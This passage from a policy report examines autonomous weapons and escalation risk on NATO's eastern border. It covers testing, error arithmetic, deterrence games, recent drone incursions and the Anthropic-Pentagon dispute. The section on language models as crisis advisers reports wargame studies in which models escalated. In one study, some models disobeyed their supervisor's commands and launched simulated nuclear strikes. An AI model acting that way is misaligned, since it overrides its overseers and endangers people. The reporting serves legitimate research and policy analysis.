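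Those attacks would also have to cover the conditions of a real war. Six landscapes, five kinds of weather, four levels of light and ten vehicle types make 1,200 combinations, and 3,000 attacks in each would come to 3.6 million. Developers can run many of these attacks on recorded video or in simulation, but only for situations that somebody thought to film or model. They can also search deliberately for inputs that make the software fail, which *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* recommends because random variation can miss rare but catastrophic errors. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, warn that even rigorously tested weapons may behave unpredictably in the field. An enemy makes this worse by looking for conditions that the testers left out.

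Limits on where weapons can be tested also narrow the range of conditions that tests cover. Resilience Media reports that airspace in Britain and the rest of Europe is largely unavailable for testing because of the danger to people nearby, which is why the British Army went to Kenya. Success in equatorial heat is weak evidence that a weapon will work in a Lithuanian winter.

*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) suggests monitoring software after deployment for signs that conditions no longer resemble the training data. Such monitoring is difficult with a one-way drone that sends nothing back. The drone could run the check itself and abandon an attack when a scene looked unfamiliar, though it would also abandon some attacks on real tanks.

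A certificate covers only the version that was tested, so rapid updates can make it out of date. Retraining a detector can improve its average performance but make it fail on images it used to get right. If engineers released a new version every week and full testing took three months, the certified version would be about 13 releases old when approved.

Wiegold (2026), in *Bundeswehr startet Ausbildung an Kamikaze-Drohnen noch in diesem Jahr*, explains that the German ministry is buying, testing and training with the drones while the companies are still developing them. German law classes the drones as munitions, so they need no approval as aircraft. Table.Media's *How the Bundeswehr wants to keep its combat drones up to date* (2026) reports that the purchase includes an innovation clause meant to keep the technology current for years. However, according to Großwald, parliament allows the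 military to buy the drones in series only after they have passed full qualification.

Refusing updates would be dangerous too, since a detector trained on last year's decoys may mistake this year's for real targets. An army could rerun a fixed set of tests on every new version and install it on a few drones first, which would limit the damage from a shared fault. Keeping the radio software separate from the target detector would let engineers respond to new jamming without changing what the drone attacks.

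### Comparing machines with people

People also make mistakes, and may make more than autonomous weapons do. Human operators have shot down an airliner and friendly jets with air defence missiles, and tired drone pilots misjudge what they see. The hit rates that CSIS collected are also higher with autonomous navigation. At the midpoints of its ranges, destroying ten targets would mean about 57 misses without autonomous navigation and about three with it. Fewer misses should mean less danger to people living nearby.

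The figures support terminal guidance and autonomous navigation. But people chose the targets for both groups of drones, so the figures don't show whether software chooses targets better than a pilot does.

A fair comparison would test people and software on the same scenes, with the same sensors and time limits, and would include jammed links and places the software had never seen. It would measure the number of attacks on wrong objects per valid target destroyed, the harm each mistake caused, how often a person or the software called off a bad attack, and whether mistakes came singly or in clusters. It would also test people and software working together, since an operator who defers to the machine may catch few of its errors.

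No army appears to have published a comparison of how often machines and people make mistakes in choosing targets. Academic tests often measure something easier. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), for example, tested public detection software on military images but merged civilian and military vehicles into one category, so its scores cannot show whether the software can tell a bus from a military vehicle. Software may well be more reliable than a person at narrow tasks, such as intercepting a fast missile over open sea with six seconds to decide. But the claim that machines make fewer mistakes is untested for choosing vehicles to attack on a road that civilians also use.

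A lower error rate would not guarantee fewer wrongful strikes. If software halved the rate but allowed an army to carry out three times as many attacks, the number of wrongful strikes would rise by half.

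## Escalation from machine errors and fast exchanges

Most mistaken strikes by autonomous weapons would not widen a war. If a drone destroys a truck belonging to its own army, no foreign government has a reason to shoot back. The danger to European security comes from the few mistaken strikes that land across a border or kill another state's soldiers. That danger depends on how the other government interprets the strike and how long it has to think.

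### Misread malfunctions and flash wars

A conflict could widen because one side mistakes a malfunction for a deliberate attack. A drone might cross a border because its navigation fails, or attack a patrol that its software has misidentified, and the other side's government would assume the action was intended. That assumption would be reasonable, because the wreckage would look much the same either way and a government that had ordered the attack might also blame a malfunction.

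A conflict could also widen even when every machine works as intended. If both sides automate their responses, the systems can react to each other faster than leaders can intervene. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear that AI will cause "flash wars" of this kind. The name recalls the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped cause a sharp fall in US share prices. Prices fell and mostly recovered within about half an hour.

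Suppose two armies face each other across a border, and each has automated a few responses:

- Army A's jammers switch on when a drone comes within two kilometres of the border.
- Army B's loitering munitions attack any jammer that cuts its drones' links.
- Army A's artillery fires at the place the munitions came from.
- Army B's artillery fires at army A's guns.

If each response takes 40 seconds, the armies go from jamming a drone to shelling each other's gun crews in two minutes. Each rule is defensible by itself. Only someone who had seen both armies' rules could spot the danger, and presumably nobody has.

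In a 2021 report, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) warned that if combat outpaces people, they could lose control over escalation and find it much harder to end a war. In *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), a commentary for the US research organisation RAND, Burgess Laird writes that leaders sometimes reduce their attacks to show that they are willing to talk, but machines programmed to exploit every opportunity might respond to the lull by advancing. A drone that selects its own targets and has no radio link would also carry on attacking after its government had agreed to a ceasefire.

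A US commission quoted by the Arms Control Association expected autonomous weapons to bring military and even humanitarian benefits, but warned that their unchecked use "potentially risks unintended conflict escalation and crisis instability".

The more immediate risk is that one side will mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack, since this takes only one faulty weapon. A flash war, in which machines escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene, requires both sides to let their weapons fire without human approval, and NATO has not decided whether its own weapons may do so.

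### Three minutes on the Latvian border

The incident below is hypothetical, but parts of it have happened. On 1 September 2026, during a Ukrainian attack on western Russia, a drone flew towards the Estonian city of Narva and then turned back (Myronyshena, 2026, *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*). On 11 November, two drones spent only one or two minutes in Latvian airspace (Latvia's Ministry of Defence, *Naktī uz 11. novembri Latvijas gaisa telpā ielidojuši trīs bezpilota lidaparāti*). On 27 November, Latvia launched an interceptor drone at another intruder, but the interceptor returned to its launch site (Cole, 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*).

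Suppose a future interceptor can select targets by itself and flies at 300 kilometres an hour. Its crew is on alert five kilometres from the Russian border when a stray Ukrainian attack drone crosses into Latvia at 180 kilometres an hour. A Russian helicopter is hunting the same drone on the Russian side of the border.

| Time | What happens | Who could still stop it | What they would know |
|---|---|---|---|
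| 0:00 | The drone enters Latvia | The Latvian duty officer, by keeping the interceptor on the ground | The drone's speed and course, but not who sent it |
| 1:30 | The interceptor takes off, half a minute after the drone has turned back | The operator, by recalling the interceptor | That the drone is leaving, if the screen is up to date |
| 2:00 | The drone re-enters Russia, and Russian jamming cuts the interceptor's radio link | Nobody, unless the designers made the interceptor break off when it loses the link | The operator knows that the link is dead |
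| 2:30 | A false satellite signal puts the interceptor's calculated position in Latvia, and it crosses the border | Nobody in Latvia | Latvian radar may show the crossing |
| 3:15 | Nearly four kilometres inside Russia, the interceptor's software selects the helicopter and the interceptor destroys it | The helicopter's crew, by dodging | That something small is approaching fast |
| 4:00 | A Russian battery has traced the interceptor to its launch site | The battery's commander, unless the battery returns fire automatically | That a drone came from Latvia and the helicopter is down |
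| 10:00 and later | Reports reach Riga, Moscow and NATO | Political leaders | Riga knows what it ordered, and Moscow knows what it lost |

After two minutes, nobody in Latvia can stop the attack. The designers may have had a good reason to let the interceptor continue without a link, because Russia is most likely to use jamming when Latvia most needs its interceptors. Programming the interceptor never to cross the border would not have helped either, because its position data was wrong.

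At four minutes, the Latvian operator may not know that a helicopter was involved, but knows that nobody ordered an attack on one. The Russian commander knows about the helicopter but not about the lost link. If the commander waits, the two governments have a serious dispute over one dead crew. If the battery fires automatically, soldiers may die on both sides before either leader hears about the incident. Latvia could later show Russia the operator's log, but Moscow would have trouble checking that it was genuine.

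This exact sequence is unlikely because several things would have to go wrong at once, although multiple safeguards did fail together in 2003, when the Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado.

Today's procedures give more people the chance to stop a shootdown. When French jets shot down a drone over eastern Latvia on 8 June 2026, NATO made the final decision, according to LA.LV's *“Šādi incidenti atkārtosies!” Rinkēvičs komentē drona notriekšanu Latvijas teritorijā* (2026). A pilot also had to pull the trigger. A cheap interceptor that a local crew launches in 90 seconds might need only one officer's approval.

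### The arithmetic of rare errors

Even a very reliable system will probably make a mistake if it makes enough decisions. If each decision has the same chance *p* of going wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance *P* of at least one error in *n* decisions is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here, 1 − p is the chance that one decision goes right, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all of them do.

For illustration, suppose that sensors along a border produce 3,000 tracks a day, and software has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly attacking each one. That makes 1,095,000 tracks a year, and the chance of at least one wrongful engagement in a year is about 67%. These numbers do not describe any real system, and the result depends heavily on the error rate:

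| Chance of a wrongful engagement per track | At least one in 30 days | At least one in a year | At least one in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9% | 67% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.9% | 10% | 42% |

To keep the yearly chance below 1%, the error rate would have to be below about one in 109 million.

The formula assumes a constant error rate, but a crisis would bring more jamming, more decoys and probably looser rules for opening fire. If the rate rose a hundredfold for ten days, the chance of at least one wrongful engagement during that period would be 95%.

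The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which they are not if drones share a software fault. If errors came in batches of ten, with the same long-run average, the chance of any errors in a given year would fall from 67% to about 10%, but each batch would look more like the result of an order.

A human reviewer who caught nine out of ten errors would also cut the yearly risk to about 10%, though automation bias could make that catch rate unrealistic.

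Most importantly, *P* is the chance of a mistake, not of a war. Suppose that one wrongful engagement in 50 killed somebody from the other side, and one in 20 of those led to retaliation. The chance of retaliation would be only about 0.1% a year. Nobody knows the real fractions, which affect the risk of retaliation as much as the error rate.

### How governments responded to stray drones

The drone incursions of 2025 and 2026 offer some evidence of how European governments react to such incidents. On the night of 9 September 2025, more than 30 unarmed drones, apparently from Russia, entered Poland. Allied forces shot down up to four of them. Poland then called for consultations under Article 4 of NATO's treaty, which any ally can do when it feels threatened. It did not invoke Article 5, the mutual-defence clause. On 12 September, NATO began Eastern Sentry, an operation to strengthen its defences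 against such incursions.

Many of the intruders in 2026 were Ukrainian drones that had strayed during attacks on Russian ports and refineries near the Baltic Sea. In March, drones came down in all three Baltic states and Finland. One hit the chimney of an Estonian power station, and Finnish authorities found another with an unexploded warhead. Ukraine apologised to Finland, and the Baltic governments mostly blamed Russia for starting the war.

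On 7 May, two drones entered Latvia from Russia and struck an empty fuel depot in Rēzekne, 40 kilometres from the border. Ukraine's foreign minister confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian and said Russia had deliberately diverted them with electronic warfare (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). Ukraine has an obvious interest in blaming Russia, but if the minister was right, Russia can make a Ukrainian weapon hit a NATO country without firing anything itself.

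Latvian officials initially said that nobody shot the drones down because they could not guarantee the safety of people on the ground. The defence minister, Andris Sprūds, then said that such drones must be shot down, but the prime minister had lost confidence in him and he resigned. Because restraint led to his resignation, his successors have a reason to fire sooner.

NATO began to fire more often. On 19 May, a Romanian jet destroyed a drone over Estonia after officials waited until it was safe for the people below. The shootdown in Latvia followed on 8 June, and Latvia's Ministry of Defence again blamed Russian electronic warfare for the incursion (*Latvijas gaisa telpā sabiedroto iznīcinātāji notrieca ārvalstu bezpilota lidaparātu*). Jets shot down another drone over Latvia in August (Euronews, *NATO Baltic Air Policing jets shoot down drone over Latvia*, 2026) and one over Lithuania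 in September (The Irish Times, *Nato jets shoot down drone violating Lithuania’s airspace*, 2026).

Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026) describes a night in November when the allies detected four drones and dozens of suspected weather balloons moving from Belarus towards NATO's border. Commanders would understandably want software to help sort that many objects.

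Russia interpreted the same incidents differently, accusing the Baltic states of letting Ukraine use their airspace, which they denied. In July, Deputy Foreign Minister Mikhail Galuzin told the Russian state outlet Sputnik that Latvia could not take part in strikes on Russia under NATO's protection without facing consequences (*NATO Shield Won't Save Latvia From Russian Retaliation*, 2026). Western officials were also suspicious. The Irish Times' *Fears of Russian ‘provocation’ in Baltic region as pressure mounts on Kremlin* (2026) cites sources from two countries who thought Moscow might test NATO's unity. Governments that expect a provocation are more likely to mistake an accident for one.

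None of these incidents led to fighting between NATO and Russia, which is good evidence that governments can tolerate stray drones. It is weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, because people decided whether to shoot. The drones that hit the Baltic states in spring also killed nobody, which Höller thinks was mostly luck, and many of them belonged to a friendly country. Even 30 similar incidents without retaliation would be statistically compatible with a retaliation risk of up to about 10% per incident.

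In an earlier case, in November 2022, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Early reports blamed Russia, but Poland and its allies investigated before responding and concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air defence missile. They had time to investigate because no automatic system fired back.

Onboard target selection could make stray drones more dangerous. A drone flying to fixed coordinates usually comes down somewhere arbitrary if it loses its way. One with software that searches for fuel tanks may instead attack fuel tanks in the wrong country. There is no sign that this happened in Rēzekne, but the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia reportedly carried target-selection software.

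### Wargames with autonomous weapons

No real crisis has pitted two sides' autonomous weapons against each other on a large scale, so researchers use wargames. The best-known is in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It was set in a future in which China dominated its region while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to counterbalance it, and all four had AI and autonomous systems.

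The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Yuna Wong, the study's first author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated in ways the players had not expected and could not manage. The game escalated until people died, and the first deaths "really raised the temperature". Her team had wondered whether robots might instead destroy each other without anyone caring.

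Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve. Giving machines more freedom to fire can signal that a government will not back down, but only if the opponent notices. Because the change is in software, the opponent might miss it or discover it only when a weapon fires.

The game's lesson about speed should apply in Europe, because automated systems leave leaders little time anywhere. The problem of signalling with software settings should apply too. However, much of an Asian conflict would take place at sea, where machines could fight for a while without killing anyone. NATO's eastern border runs past villages, roads and guard posts, so the first deaths might come sooner there. NATO would also have to coordinate 32 governments while a war is already under way in a neighbouring country.

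The game is only suggestive evidence, because it was one exploratory exercise and the machines' behaviour presumably depended on the designers' assumptions about them. Laird also co-wrote the study, so his commentary and the game are not independent support for the same worry.

More recent games also focus on China. Breaking Defense reports on an exercise by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, about collisions and other incidents between uncrewed vehicles. The participating experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for their own machines even if China refused or cheated. CNAS (2024) likewise warns that incidents with uncrewed systems could lead to a war that neither government wants. The argument for adopting safety rules unilaterally would also apply to Russia, since a NATO interceptor that reliably turns back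 at the border prevents the incident in the table whatever Russia does.

### Language models as crisis advisers

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) summarises an influential 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues put large language models in charge of imaginary countries. Eight copies of a model each played a country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested showed some initial escalation, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in its timing. The model that escalated most was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training from human feedback.

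Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. They also describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which some of 12 newer models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes, a problem that better reasoning did not solve.

Elbaum and Panter tried to reduce escalation with simple changes that any user could make. They ran a version of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They scored each action from −2, for steps such as starting peace talks, to 60, for nuclear escalation. The baseline average was 6.37.

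| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | — |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | Not stated | 8% |
| Ask the model to weigh its aims against unintended reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Make the model's output much less random | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The de-escalation prompt also eliminated nuclear actions, which were already rare. Some escalation remained under every condition. The study used one model, with ten runs per change, and did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A model that gave in to every demand could therefore score very well while giving advice no government would want.

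These experiments show that a model's tendency to escalate depends partly on its instructions, so a bad result with one prompt does not prove that the model is unsuitable. But a government can control only its own prompts. A model that does not tend to escalate by default could still recommend something dangerous if an anxious official asked it for the strongest possible response.

It is also hard to judge a model without knowing what people would do in its place. *Human vs. Machine: Behavioral Differences*, a 2024 experiment unrelated to the Cipher Brief article with a similar title, gave 107 national security experts a fictional US-China crisis and compared their choices with simulated ones from language models. The experts and the models behaved differently. Most of the models in these studies are now several generations old.

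None of this work tests weapon guidance. An interceptor's object detector is not used to choose between peace talks and nuclear threats. In the Latvian incident, a language model would matter only after the helicopter had gone down, when staff officers might ask one to summarise the reports and suggest responses. They could well do so, because developers are already integrating language models into the software for NATO's planned border zone.

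### Losing machines instead of crews

There is also a good case that uncrewed weapons make crises less dangerous, because leaders find it easier to accept the loss of a machine than the loss of a crew. After Iran shot down a US surveillance drone in June 2019, President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the downing of an uncrewed drone. In March 2023, a Russian fighter collided with a US drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. Washington protested but did not retaliate militarily. If a crew had died in either incident, the pressure to respond would have been far greater.

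In a similar incident in February 2026, a Swedish patrol boat jammed a drone from a Russian intelligence ship as it approached the port of Malmö, where a French aircraft carrier was at anchor. The drone disappeared from radar, and there were no casualties.

Automated defences could also prevent deaths that would make restraint politically difficult. If the drones in Rēzekne had hit a school during lessons, Latvia's government would have faced much stronger demands to act against somebody. A reliable interceptor would have spared it those demands without putting a pilot at risk.

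CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* argues that governments may be more willing to escalate when their own personnel are safe. It adds that governments have no settled understanding of which actions against uncrewed systems are unacceptable. When China seized a US underwater drone in 2016, the two governments disagreed about whether the seizure was lawful. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) similarly expect the prospect of fewer casualties to encourage strong states to enter small conflicts with each other, and some of these conflicts could then grow.

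The evidence for this is mixed. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, used a mathematical model of two major powers confronting each other over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the chance of success, reducing the economic cost and increasing the political benefits, though none of these effects was guaranteed. But the dissertation found that robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russian public support for a military intervention.

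The examples of restraint mostly involve the loss of a machine, not the worst kind of incident, in which a machine kills people. Trump's reason for holding back in 2019 would not have applied to the Russian helicopter crew. The case for automation is therefore strongest for interceptors that can reliably tell a drone from a crewed aircraft, even when jamming has cut them off from their operators.

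## Deterrence, arms competition and nuclear risk

An interceptor that stops a stray drone may keep a crisis from growing. NATO's planners also hope that machines at the border will prevent a war by convincing Russia that an invasion would fail. Their success depends on what Russia's leaders believe about the machines, and on whether the machines supplement NATO's soldiers or replace them.

### Soldiers as a tripwire, machines as a barrier

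Since 2017, NATO has kept multinational battalions in Poland and the Baltic states. They acted as a *tripwire*, since they were always too weak to stop a Russian army. An invasion of Latvia would kill Canadians and an invasion of Estonia would kill Britons, which would make it hard for Canada and Britain to stay out of the war. The economist Thomas Schelling made this argument in the 1960s about the Western garrison in Berlin. The political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast questioned it in 2021, arguing that small tripwire forces deter poorly, partly because an attacker can take what it wants before larger forces arrive.

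*Deterrence by denial* works by making an attack look likely to fail. Drones are well suited to this, but they make poor tripwires, which are forces stationed where an attack on them would draw their country into the war. Leaders accept the loss of a machine more easily than the loss of a crew, so destroying a thousand Canadian drones in Latvia would do little to commit Canada to fight.

A simple version of the attacker's calculation shows the difference. Suppose Russia values a piece of territory at G and has a chance s of keeping it. The attack costs L in soldiers and equipment, and it has a chance w of setting off a wider war that would cost W. Attacking pays if:

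s × G > L + w × W

Denial lowers s and raises L, while a tripwire raises w. All the numbers in the table are illustrative, with G set at 100 and W at 1,000.

| Defence | Chance of keeping the land (s) | Cost of attacking (L) | Chance of a wider war (w) | Attacker's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troops only | 60% | 20 | 3% | +10 |
| Machines added to the troops | 40% | 30 | 3% | −20 |
| The same machines in place of the troops | 40% | 30 | 0.5% | +5 |
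| Much better machines in place of the troops | 20% | 40 | 0.5% | −25 |

In this example, adding machines to the troops deters the attack, but replacing the troops with the same machines does not. Machines alone can deter only if they are good enough to make up for losing the tripwire that the troops provided.

NATO's plan keeps soldiers behind the uncrewed zone, so it most resembles the second row. Cuts to the US presence in Europe could push it towards the third. Fix and Fiott (2026), in *Europe’s Defense Dilemma*, expect a Pentagon review to lead to such cuts, and warn that US disengagement could also weaken belief in the American nuclear guarantee. If Russia thought the United States would stay out, it would have less to fear from a wider war. Van Rij (2026), in *Europeanising NATO*, concludes that the European allies and Canada must be able to defend Europe with minimal US reinforcement.

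The war in Ukraine is good evidence that drones help defenders. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026), a former Ukrainian defence minister argues that earlier leaps in military technology generally favoured attackers, but drones currently favour defenders because they quickly find and strike any force that gathers to advance. *Ukraine's Drone War* (Kasapoğlu) describes a belt about 20 miles deep along the front where Ukrainian drones wear down Russian forces.

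This is weaker evidence for autonomous weapons, because people fly or aim most of those drones. Zagorodnyuk calls fully autonomous weapons immature. Autonomy might matter more to Estonia or Latvia, which would struggle to find enough pilots, but nobody has yet held a front with drones that choose their own targets.

Russia has also adapted by sending groups of two to five soldiers forward. Zagorodnyuk expects it to combine similar infiltration with massed drones and missiles against NATO, and says that exercises in 2025 revealed a "shocking lack of preparedness". Software built to detect tanks could miss three soldiers walking through a wood, and software that detects people would have to distinguish them from civilians.

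Ukraine's drones have slowed Russia's advances and increased Russian losses, but Russia is still attacking. Dissuading a government before it has committed to a war may be easier, but only if it judges the defence correctly. Moscow did not in 2022, when it expected a quick victory.

An automatic defence could in principle be a stronger commitment than a tripwire force. A quick land grab relies on allied governments hesitating, and a machine that already has permission to fire does not wait for their decision. However, this deters Russia only if it knows about the permission beforehand. Russia can see a battalion and perhaps count launchers, but it cannot see whether the launchers would fire without approval. NATO would therefore have to announce permissions that its members have not agreed on, and it would lose the option of holding fire after a mistake.

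### When a first strike pays

Large drone forces can also make a crisis more dangerous, if each side could destroy much of the other's force by attacking first.

In a simple example, two sides have 1,000 attack drones each, and every drone has a 50% chance of destroying its target. Side A launches 200 drones, two at each of 100 targets, which destroys three quarters of the targets and leaves A with 800 drones. If side B keeps its drones in 100 stores of ten, it loses 750 and has 250 left. If B hides every drone separately, it loses only 75 and has 925 left.

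Striking first improves the attacker's balance of drones if each attacking drone destroys, on average, more than one enemy drone. Nuclear strategists worried about missiles with several warheads for the same reason, because one incoming warhead could destroy all of a missile's warheads in its silo. Dispersing forces removes most of the advantage of striking first. Drones that fit in a van are fairly easy to disperse, but aircraft, large radars and ammunition depots are much harder to disperse and are worth far more than the drones that could destroy them.

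How threatening drones look to the other side also depends on their range. Short-range drones behind a border ditch can't disarm an opponent, but Zagorodnyuk describes a newer class that strikes command posts, air defences and reserves 30 to 300 kilometres behind the front. If NATO placed thousands of these in Latvia, Russia could reasonably see them as preparation for a first strike, and Latvia could say the same about Russian ones in Pskov.

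Autonomy makes a surprise attack easier to organise. According to Euromaidan Press, pilots struggle to operate more than five drones at once, whereas AI might control hundreds. A simultaneous attack by 1,000 drones would take 200 pilots at that rate, and training and assembling them might reveal the plan.

New software also loses its value quickly. In Ukraine, each side adapts to the other's drones within months or weeks. A government with a drone that its rival can't yet jam or fool may be tempted to use it before the rival adapts, although it can't be sure the drone will work as well as it hopes.

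### Why two states might automate when neither wants to

Nadibaidze's second claim was that states may automate in response to each other until all of them are less secure. A simple game-theoretic model shows when that would happen.

Each of two states chooses either to *restrain*, by requiring human approval for every attack, or to *automate*, by letting its weapons select and attack targets. Each number measures how good an outcome is for one state, and the other state's payoffs mirror these.

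| | The rival restrains | The rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **This state restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **This state automates** | 3 | 2 |

Two rival states do best if neither automates its weapons, because neither then has to fear fast-moving accidents. A state that automates alone gains speed but has to accept its own machines' errors. A state does worst if it holds back while its rival automates, because it would be slower in a war.

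Each state does best by matching what it expects its rival to do, so the outcome depends on trust. Let q be one state's estimate of the chance that its rival will choose restraint. Restraint is then worth 4q on average and automation is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so restraint is better only if q is above two thirds. A state that puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 60% will therefore automate, even though both states would prefer that neither did.

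With other payoffs, the threshold is:

q* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

Here R is the payoff from mutual restraint, T from automating alone, P from both automating and S from restraining alone.

| Change | Payoff | How sure a state must be of its rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | — | 67% |
| Being slower does less harm | S rises from 0 to 1 | 50% |
| A lead in speed is worth less | T falls from 3 to 2 | 50% |
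| Accidents make mutual automation worse | P falls from 2 to 1 | 50% |
| Mutual automation is worse than being slower | P falls from 2 to −1 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |
| A lead is worth more than mutual restraint | T rises from 3 to 5 | Automation is best whatever the rival does |

The last row is the well-known prisoner's dilemma. Restraint can survive even there if the states face the same choice repeatedly and each would answer cheating by automating for good. The cheat gains 1 per round until its rival notices, and loses 2 per round afterwards. If noticing takes k rounds, restraint holds when:

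δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = 1/3

δ is the value a state puts on the next round relative to the current one. If the rival notices after one round, δ needs to be only about 0.33. If it takes ten rounds, δ has to be about 0.90, so only very patient governments would keep their word. This is a serious problem for autonomous weapons, because a rival may not notice a software update that removes human approval.

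Ukraine and Russia are well past mutual restraint. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, says in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". Euromaidan Press reports that Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, has warned that the first side to achieve a breakthrough in AI may gain an insurmountable advantage in a period beginning around 2027. Whether or not he is right, a government that believes him will see a stronger incentive to automate before its opponents do.

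Rumours can have a similar effect by lowering q. Small Wars Journal notes that states may begin adapting to unconfirmed reports, such as that of the Ukrainian "Terminator" test. Reassuring evidence goes out of date quickly. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. About a year later, a Russian drone reportedly chose its own target in Zaporizhzhia (Katola, 2026).

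The game leaves out a useful middle option, in which a state could automate its defences against drones but still require human approval for attacks on people. This would reduce the harm from being slower without giving its neighbours much to fear.

### One drone under five national policies

Promises of human control could encourage restraint by raising q, but only if they rule out what the rival fears. The promises made by five European governments would probably differ on whether to allow a drone like the one in Zaporizhzhia, which people send to a single petrol station and whose software then looks for fuel tanks.

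The French and Russian positions below, and Britain's 2017 definition, come from Nadibaidze. The German entry comes from a paper that Germany, France and five other European states submitted to the CCW in 2022. The Ukrainian rules come from UNITED24 Media's description in August 2026. The last column is an interpretation, since none of the governments has ruled on this example.

| Country | Declared position | Probable view of the drone |
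|---|---|---|
| France | Ban "fully" autonomous weapons and regulate "partially" autonomous ones (2021) | Partially autonomous, because people set the place and the type of target |
| Britain | An autonomous system can understand "higher-level intent and direction" (2017); no weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" (2022) | Not autonomous under the first text, and unclear under the second |
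| Germany | Ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate others (2022) | Regulated, not banned |
| Russia | Keep human control, but with no treaty ban (2021) and with each state choosing its own methods (2026) | Under human control, because people chose the petrol station |
| Ukraine | Defence ministry rules bar fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stage, but there is no official policy on autonomous weapons (2026) | Forbidden |

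A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the British definition was "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. All five governments now have the CCW's common description of an autonomous weapon, but each still decides how much human control is enough.

These differences can cause false alarm or false reassurance. Under its 2017 definition, Britain could have truthfully denied having any autonomous weapons while fielding this drone, and Russia might have taken the denial for a lie. Ukraine would have learned nothing useful about the drones over Zaporizhzhia from Russia's promise of human control. In May 2021, a few months before Nadibaidze's essay quoted that promise, Russia's defence minister said the country had begun producing "combat robots capable of fighting on their own".

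A sensible rival gives more weight to what a state does than to what it declares. Fedorov has described tests of a kind that the ministry's rules appear to forbid, which doesn't help Ukraine's credibility.

### American systems and the Anthropic dispute

NATO's shared principles on military AI depended on American leadership, according to a brief on AI in *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a series from the Estonian think tank ICDS. Europeans assumed that weapons they bought from the United States would follow those principles. The brief says that Washington now increasingly puts speed first and rejects regulatory constraints. The German Marshall Fund (2026) finds that the United States and its allies have no foundational standard for military AI.

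A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an American AI company, made the change public. The Pentagon was using Anthropic's Claude models for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

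In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy and wrote that fully autonomous ones might also prove critical. He objected that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and that the necessary oversight does not exist. He also accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

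The Pentagon also has fairly strong reasons for its demand. An army can't easily plan operations if a supplier may forbid a lawful mission, and voters can remove a government but not a company's management. In March, Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, a Californian judge called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The judges voted two to one, and the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a security risk. Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider (Law360,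 *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

The case has little direct bearing on strike drones, whose object detectors are much smaller programs that many companies can build. It matters more for the software that sorts alerts and suggests options to commanders. If European forces use American software for these tasks, a contract dispute in Washington could change what the software is allowed to do or whether they can use it.

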